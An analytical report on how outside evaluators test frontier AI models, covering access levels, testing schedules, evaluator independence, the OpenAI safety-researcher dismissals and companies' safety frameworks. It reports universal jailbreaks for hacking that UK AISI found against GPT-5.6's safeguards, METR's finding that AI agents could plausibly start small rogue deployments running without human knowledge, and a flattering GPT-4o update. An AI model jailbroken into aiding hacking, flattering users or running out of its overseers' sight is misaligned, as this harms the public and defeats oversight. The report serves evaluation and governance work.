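With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning. They may also get a version that rarely refuses requests. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal activity. Developers may also give evaluators information about the training data, the product's set-up, their own test results and their safeguards.

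The proposal combines these features into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Sudden leaps in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

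By this standard, the week evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls short of even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They know of no outside evaluator that has tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, evaluators who can see the model's probabilities need fewer samples for a precise estimate. Giving them more information helps less, because they may not have time to read it. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses.

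A longer period can make the snapshot problem worse. If evaluators start 20 business days before the launch and the developer keeps training the model, the evaluators may test a version that customers never receive. Readers therefore need to know how much the developer changed the model and its safeguards after the tests, which the three levels leave out.

### Testing during training

One remedy is to start testing much earlier and keep testing. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general ability, and again after important changes to a released product, such as adding web search.

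Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The incident is good evidence that final tests come too late for some risks, but weaker evidence that outsiders would have prevented the harm, since OpenAI's own staff had the access Apollo wants and did not prevent it.

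GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence that earlier test results have more influence. OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards after its own hacking finding, weeks before the release, but kept selling the model when UK AISI published its higher figure for supply-chain attacks weeks after the release. Timing alone may not explain the different responses, because the first finding was also OpenAI's own and had consequences under its safety framework, whereas the second came from an outside body and had no threshold attached.

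Developers have begun trying continuous outside testing. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing models during training, evaluation and internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such work permanent, with detailed public reports at least every three months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's arrangements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. The pilot is too recent to show whether findings made during training change release decisions.

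### Fixed minimum periods

A required waiting period would keep a launch date from cutting safety testing short. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, proposes one version. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a model snapshot. The developer could then use that snapshot only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90.

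The hash deals with part of the snapshot problem, because a developer that changed the weights would have to register a new snapshot. It would not detect changes to filters or other safeguards outside the model, which were the source of the uncertainty about GPT-5.5. The proposal lets the developer keep training during the wait, partly because a ban would encourage developers to save fewer snapshots for testing.

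A fixed waiting period would make time for tests but would not require anyone to act on the results. A developer could wait 10 days, receive a bad result and use the model on the eleventh. The period might still make delay less disruptive, since the company would know from the start that it couldn't promise customers an earlier date. It would also delay models whose tests found nothing, which would hurt the developer more if rivals didn't have to wait. So far, the case for such a mandatory wait rests on argument, not on results from a developer that has tried it.

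### Retesting the final configuration

The obvious lesson of GPT-5.5 is to let the same testers attack the repaired version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI and UK AISI did this several times with GPT-5.5's successor. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. In every round up to the July launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

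OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that a successful retest of GPT-5.5 might well have found another jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, however, the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and see immediately how the filters had classified each request, so the hours it needed don't show how long an attacker would take.

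Retesting is the best supported of these remedies for checking whether a repair has worked. Its effect on releases is less clear, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though every round had found a new bypass. If testers always find something, "no jailbreaks" is not a workable standard. A developer could instead set a minimum for how much expert effort a jailbreak takes, and announce that minimum before the final round.

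### Testing after release

Testing can continue once people are using a model. UK AISI received a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing its pre-release results. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview, before making the model broadly available. A preview is a useful compromise because it exposes fewer people to a fault and comes before the company has completed its launch.

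The repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to Fable 5's safeguards are fairly good evidence that results can still matter at this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on computers they control, so they could change the product without withdrawing it. These cases also fit the idea that late findings mostly lead to quick repairs.

Testing after release can't undo harm that has already happened. By the time OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, people had been using it for days. If a late test finds a danger in an open-weight model, people can be warned, but the developer can't repair or recall copies already downloaded.

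## Does it matter who commissions, pays for and publishes the evaluation?

The developer of an unreleased model chooses its outside testers, decides what they can see and how much time they get, and often has a say in what they publish. Testers who hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody there asks them to. The best evidence of how far such incentives can distort findings comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

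### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

As safeguards, the scheme's rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

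*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that four economists ran with the board. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
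- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

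Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they could not choose as clients, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

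### Why honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. When they found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. An honest audit therefore exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of severe penalties.

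The researchers introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to skip the work. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

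AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest, but their bias would be harder to detect because two honest teams can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. No public evidence suggests that AI evaluators invent results, as many auditors in Gujarat seem to have done, but an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could run fewer difficult tests or describe a bad result more gently.

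### What a lenient evaluator does to a result

Suppose Larch's model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluator running Larch's usual test is afraid of losing access, so it passes half of the models that the test flags. Out of 1,000 such models, this evaluator would report 57 as flagged instead of 114, and 8 of the 57 would be dangerous. A model reported as flagged would still have about a 14% chance of being dangerous, the same as with an honest evaluator.

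A pass would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Of the 943 models that passed, 12 would be dangerous, so the risk after a pass would be about 1.3% instead of 0.5%. That is above the 1.1% at which Larch's cheap safeguards were worth adding, so Larch should add them even when the model passes. A pass would be stronger evidence if the evaluator hid only the least serious findings.

Readers can largely trust unfavorable findings from an evaluator on good terms with the developer, but have reason to give less weight to favorable ones. For example, Apollo Research's advice against using an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 is more convincing because Anthropic had requested the tests and Apollo had nothing obvious to gain by displeasing it.

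### What METR gets from developers

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and accepting no payment for assessing companies or their models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage, which also support its own research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could evaluate without an invitation.

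A central fund like Gujarat's would solve only part of the problem for METR, because the main thing it needs from developers is access. Developers also have more than one reason to give testers access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions checking its safety claims, guarding against blind spots and building trust. A tester who finds a blind spot helps the developer guard against it, but may also make it harder to build trust.

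### Publishing with the developer's approval

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

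METR explained at the top of the post that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could also freely publish anything that relied only on facts that were now public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly states that METR has never meant to present itself as an auditor.

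The right to block a post matters even if OpenAI never uses it. METR's staff knew while writing that the company would read the post before the public did. And if OpenAI had blocked it, outsiders might never have learned that it existed, so they can't tell from published posts how often a company objects.

OpenAI had some good reasons to want a review. An evaluator could reveal a trade secret without realising it, and a company that couldn't prevent this would probably share less. METR considers such reviews reasonable for protecting trade secrets. A narrower right to remove specified confidential facts, but not conclusions, would protect the same secrets.

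### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried something closer to this in a pilot study of four companies, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

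| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | AI agents inside four companies |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | No company could veto the report, but each could remove or anonymise its own private information |
| Withdrawal | METR's note does not mention it | A company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information |
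| Main gain | Findings about a named model near its release | Evidence about models the public could not test |
| Main loss | OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions | Readers could not easily compare the companies |

The four companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it. METR made minor edits for accuracy but did not need the companies' approval to publish. This gave METR more independence than it had in the later Sol evaluation.

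METR disclosed what it gave up to get the companies to take part. It challenged redactions only when the case was fairly strong. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Companies could also leave quietly, so readers can't know whether another one started the process and dropped out.

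METR disclosed that the need to keep good relations with companies influenced its decisions to leave out weak claims. Leaving out weak claims is good practice in any report, so readers can't tell which ones METR would have left out anyway.

The report's timing also limited its effect on releases. METR designed the study to be repeated periodically rather than before each launch, so it produced no finding that a company could apply to a particular model. Its most likely effect is to change how a company's leaders think, for example by persuading them that internal use deserves as much scrutiny as a public release.

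### Can a partner be critical?

METR has published criticism of a company it works with. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, it was much more critical of another Anthropic risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

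The second review shows that a close partner can publicly reject a company's reasoning, but it is not evidence that the rejection changed a release. Criticising an argument also strains the relationship less than telling a company a week before launch that its model is unsafe.

Close access also makes an evaluator's work harder to check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. This protects the companies, but it keeps most of METR's staff from questioning the work until it is nearly finished.

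### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal and external evaluators both depend on employees to answer questions and explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could do this.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. Three days later, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

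On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning easy to monitor. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published a letter on 8 October, the company said that a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement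 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publicly describe the violations or link them to METR.

The three researchers disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow company policy, but internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". They also wrote that Balesni had checked with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They denied leaking information about new, harder-to-monitor models to a news site.

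OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, Wang later asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak also gave a more specific account on social media. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

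The public can't settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the policies that applied when the researchers sent them. Both sides have an interest in how outsiders see the dismissals. Their accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have approved of Korbak talking to METR and still objected to particular information that Korbak shared. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect secrets, especially about a security incident, and METR keeps such information from most of its staff.

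The most obvious disagreement is over whether OpenAI's rules were clear. If they were, OpenAI could reassure its remaining staff by publishing them, or at least by telling employees what kind of conduct broke them. Korbak and colleagues similarly asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Without such an explanation, cautious employees may ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, or answer only in writing. The evaluator could then learn much less, even if OpenAI kept every promise in their contract. The three researchers feared this effect, but no public evidence shows how much OpenAI's staff changed their behaviour.

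They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR joined OpenAI's embedded assessments in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access seemed much more restricted than Altman had promised. No public evidence connects those restrictions to the dismissals. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

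### Naming companies without their permission

Researchers who can test a product as ordinary customers need no agreement with the company. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named the three companies whose products they tested, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the maker of Face++). All three products made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women.

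Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
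| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal and ended up with lower error rates than the two it had not named. We would expect this if public embarrassment had pushed them to act. The result is some of the best evidence that an uninvited evaluation can change commercial AI products.

The design can't show how much of the improvement came from the audit. The first audit did not test Amazon's and Kairos's products, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the three companies at random, and those companies may already have been working on the problem. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have become better at recognising faces like these without improving as much on others.

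Facial analysis also suited this approach. Anyone could buy access to the products, the results were easy to understand, and a company could respond with a better model without first withdrawing the old one. None of this is true of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Outsiders can't test it, and publishing the details might help an attacker.

Researchers who audit AI systems uninvited may also face legal risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to introduce safe harbours, which would protect people who test these systems in good faith and follow accepted practice.

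### Benchmarks that may have no users

Naming a company is a much stronger form of publicity than publishing a test and hoping that someone runs it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers.

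The benchmark creators hoped companies would use their benchmarks to compare models and track progress, but often didn't know whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, and still wasn't sure if any developer had adopted it. Even two who had tried out or adapted their benchmarks with clients wanted to know more about wider use.

Interviewees who worked in industry said their companies used safety evaluations for important decisions. For these, the companies relied on internal tests, including deliberate attacks on the model, records of how people used it, and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often developed and promoted safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign, and pointed out that a bad score had no clear consequences.

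The interviews suggest that academics get little of the feedback that would help them make tests more useful. A developer could give them some by stating in its system card which public tests its leaders considered and which ones it ran only for comparison. The interviews covered only five people, recruited through professional networks and social media, who can't represent the whole field. They also don't show that developers ignored the benchmarks, since a company could use one without telling the person who made it.

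Their experience fits the evidence from Gujarat, where the pollution board received each plant's audit and could punish the plant for a bad one. A benchmark score on a website is not sent to anyone in particular, and nobody has to act on a low one.

### A proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Alongside the launch, he and colleagues proposed that frontier AI auditors assess a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

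They sort audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Today's best practice is level 1, which Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes as some outside testing with limited access. They want the leading developers to move soon to level 2, which involves deeper access. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

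The proposal contains several rules to protect auditors from the pressures that METR described.

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess.
- Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People who moved between AI companies and auditing jobs would have to wait before working on the other side.
- Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions.
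- Executives and the board would get the full report, even if the public got only a summary or a redacted version.

The last rule could matter most for release decisions. If a board saw an auditor's full objections, executives could not keep an inconvenient finding from it. The board would be better able to question a launch, though it would still have to be willing to use its power.

How auditors should be paid is less settled. The proposal calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but its summary does not choose one. There are few precedents. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, apart from their own experiment, the audited company hired the auditor directly. The experiment's random assignment of auditors would also be hard to copy soon, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, while only a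 few organisations can test the most advanced AI models.

The proposal includes something similar to back-checks. It recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of audit quality. It also calls for a nonprofit body, modelled on the US body that supervises accounting firms, that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would then have to protect their reputation with someone other than the client.

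Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain from a larger role for outside assessors. These co-authors also have more experience of outside assessment than almost anyone else. The proposal has not been tested in a trial comparable to the one in Gujarat. Insurers or government buyers could make audits a condition of doing business, and some laws will require them, but a company that volunteers for a strict audit today takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid.

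### Closeness and independence

Evaluators who work closely with a developer learn things that outsiders can't, because they can see unfinished models and ask why a test failed. They can also warn the right person before a launch date is fixed. The older research on public programmes slightly favoured internal evaluators, which gives some reason to think that people act more often on the work of evaluators close to them. In AI, UK AISI's work on Anthropic's classifiers depended on early access to unfinished safeguards and led to a redesign.

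An evaluator's independence matters most to people who can't check the evidence themselves, such as customers, investors and officials. They have good reason to discount a favourable report that the developer could have blocked. A developer's leaders may worry less about this, because they know what access they gave the evaluator and what they asked it to remove.

An independent evaluator has less chance to persuade a developer's leaders directly. The auditors in Gujarat influenced plants mainly through a regulator, and *Gender Shades* relied on publicity. An independent report on an AI model will probably have little effect on its release if it goes only to the developer, or if none of its readers can put pressure on the company.

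Different evaluators could do the two jobs. Larch could give one team desks in its office, full access and direct contact with the executive who decides on releases. A second team, chosen and paid by someone other than Larch, could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests and publish whether the results matched. Larch would have to give the second team access to the same model, and would have no say in which tests that team repeated.

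## What inside a company decides whether a bad result counts?

An evaluator with a desk in Larch's office can take a bad result straight to the executive who decides on releases. Whether the result counts then depends on what the company has promised to do about such results and whether anyone can hold the executive to that promise.

### Who decides, and who can object

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission.

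| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints | In-house experts, whose draft other staff criticise |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board | Not stated for ordinary decisions |
| What the board gets | Its safety committee can review decisions and require reports | The risk report, the decision and the staff's criticism, after the two executives have approved the report |
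| Who can change the framework | Leadership, on the group's advice | The board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic therefore seems to need someone besides its chief executive to agree to a release, while OpenAI does not. How much protection this gives depends on what happens when the two disagree, and Anthropic's policy has no rule for that. Who can change the framework may matter more. OpenAI's leaders can rewrite the rules meant to restrain them, although the board could reverse the change, whereas Anthropic's leaders need their board's approval first.

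Neither board has to approve an ordinary release. Anthropic writes its risk reports every three to six months rather than for each launch, so its directors may first read a full analysis of a model after customers have it. The one exception is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

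Google DeepMind gave the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a threshold could go on general release only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. A committee makes it harder for one executive to push a launch through, but outsiders then have more trouble learning who approved it.

### Why a written threshold might bind

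Larch's leaders could agree in January that any model above a certain score on a biology test needs a filter. They don't yet know which model or launch date the rule will affect, so they have little reason to set the score conveniently high. If a model exceeds that score in June, they can still launch it without the filter, but anyone who has read the rule can see that they broke it.

A company can easily get away with a breach that only its executives can see, so it matters what other staff know. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one recipient of those reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers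 in October 2026, which may have made raising concerns feel riskier, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Under the strictest rule in its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update.

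On 18 August, when OpenAI still thought only that Astra might be Critical, it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continuing some training of Astra under new security requirements. The company did not say whether those requirements were the missing Critical standard. OpenAI kept its promise if they were, but otherwise it should have stopped all further development once it concluded that Astra was Critical. The threshold probably led OpenAI to take expensive measures, since the company tied its strictest new requirements to the Astra finding, but the wording was too vague for outsiders to tell whether those measures were enough.

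OpenAI later argued for a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless somebody made the case for continuing it. OpenAI was still working on the framework to put this into practice.

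### The rival clause

A company can also write the exceptions into its rules in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
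- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. For example, at a 2% risk, Larch's safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 1.8 units of expected harm. Suppose a rival starts selling an equally capable model with no safeguards, and half the attackers Larch would have stopped switch to it. Larch's safeguards now prevent only 0.9 units, less than they cost.

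The rival can make the same calculation about Larch. Each company's safeguards look wasteful only while the other has none. If both had them, attackers could not avoid safeguards by switching companies, and both sets would be worth the money. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this race to the bottom, but it does little when a rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguards are more protective than none.

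No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used the clause, and it would have to announce doing so. Rivals can also influence its decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this affects a decision.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

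Anthropic's earlier policy promised more than this, committing the company to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause. Firstpost describes the old rule as requiring Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls.

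Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

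In one case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the other case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good.

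Anthropic's two promises don't cover the case in which competitors are close behind and careless, which is when a promise to pause would hurt the company most. They also don't cover less advanced models that could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic plans to keep protections for those models at least as strong as the ones it introduced with Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't explicitly promise to delay if the protections fall short. In April, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises don't cover.

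Anthropic argues that safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument is reasonable, but any company in a race can use it, including a careless one. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it knew whether keeping it would do harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. In the policy's favour, a company that would never have paused alone is at least honest when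 it stops promising to. The rule that the board and the trust must approve arguments based on rivals' behaviour is also aimed at the right weakness.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and three of those revisions changed a capability threshold. On 26 May, it rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 and judged that the model's twin, Mythos 5, was below that threshold. On 8 July, it clarified that steady overall progress would not count as crossing its AI research threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

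Anthropic said it made the May change to track the threat better, and this may well be true, because early thresholds were rough guesses. But changing a threshold just before a close decision makes it much less useful as a prior commitment. Anthropic publishes a log of each change, so outsiders can at least see the dates and ask about them.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses how much developers' safety frameworks commit them to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

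Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | What it should cover | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown dangers, and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements show it | 17% | 39% |
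| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks were weakest on three points. Most developers scored near zero on plans to look for unforeseen dangers. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. For models that escape human control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

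The scores on governance bear most directly on whether a bad result can stop a launch. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in detail. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and many companies wrote only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. These gaps are harder to excuse than the technical ones because companies in other industries have long appointed risk officers.

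Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents, not their conduct, so a low score doesn't show that a company behaves carelessly. Their criteria follow a proposal that co-author Siméon Campos had published earlier, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A high score can also become outdated. The top-scoring version of Anthropic's policy still included the promise to pause, which the company dropped the following February.

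### Are the frameworks just for show?

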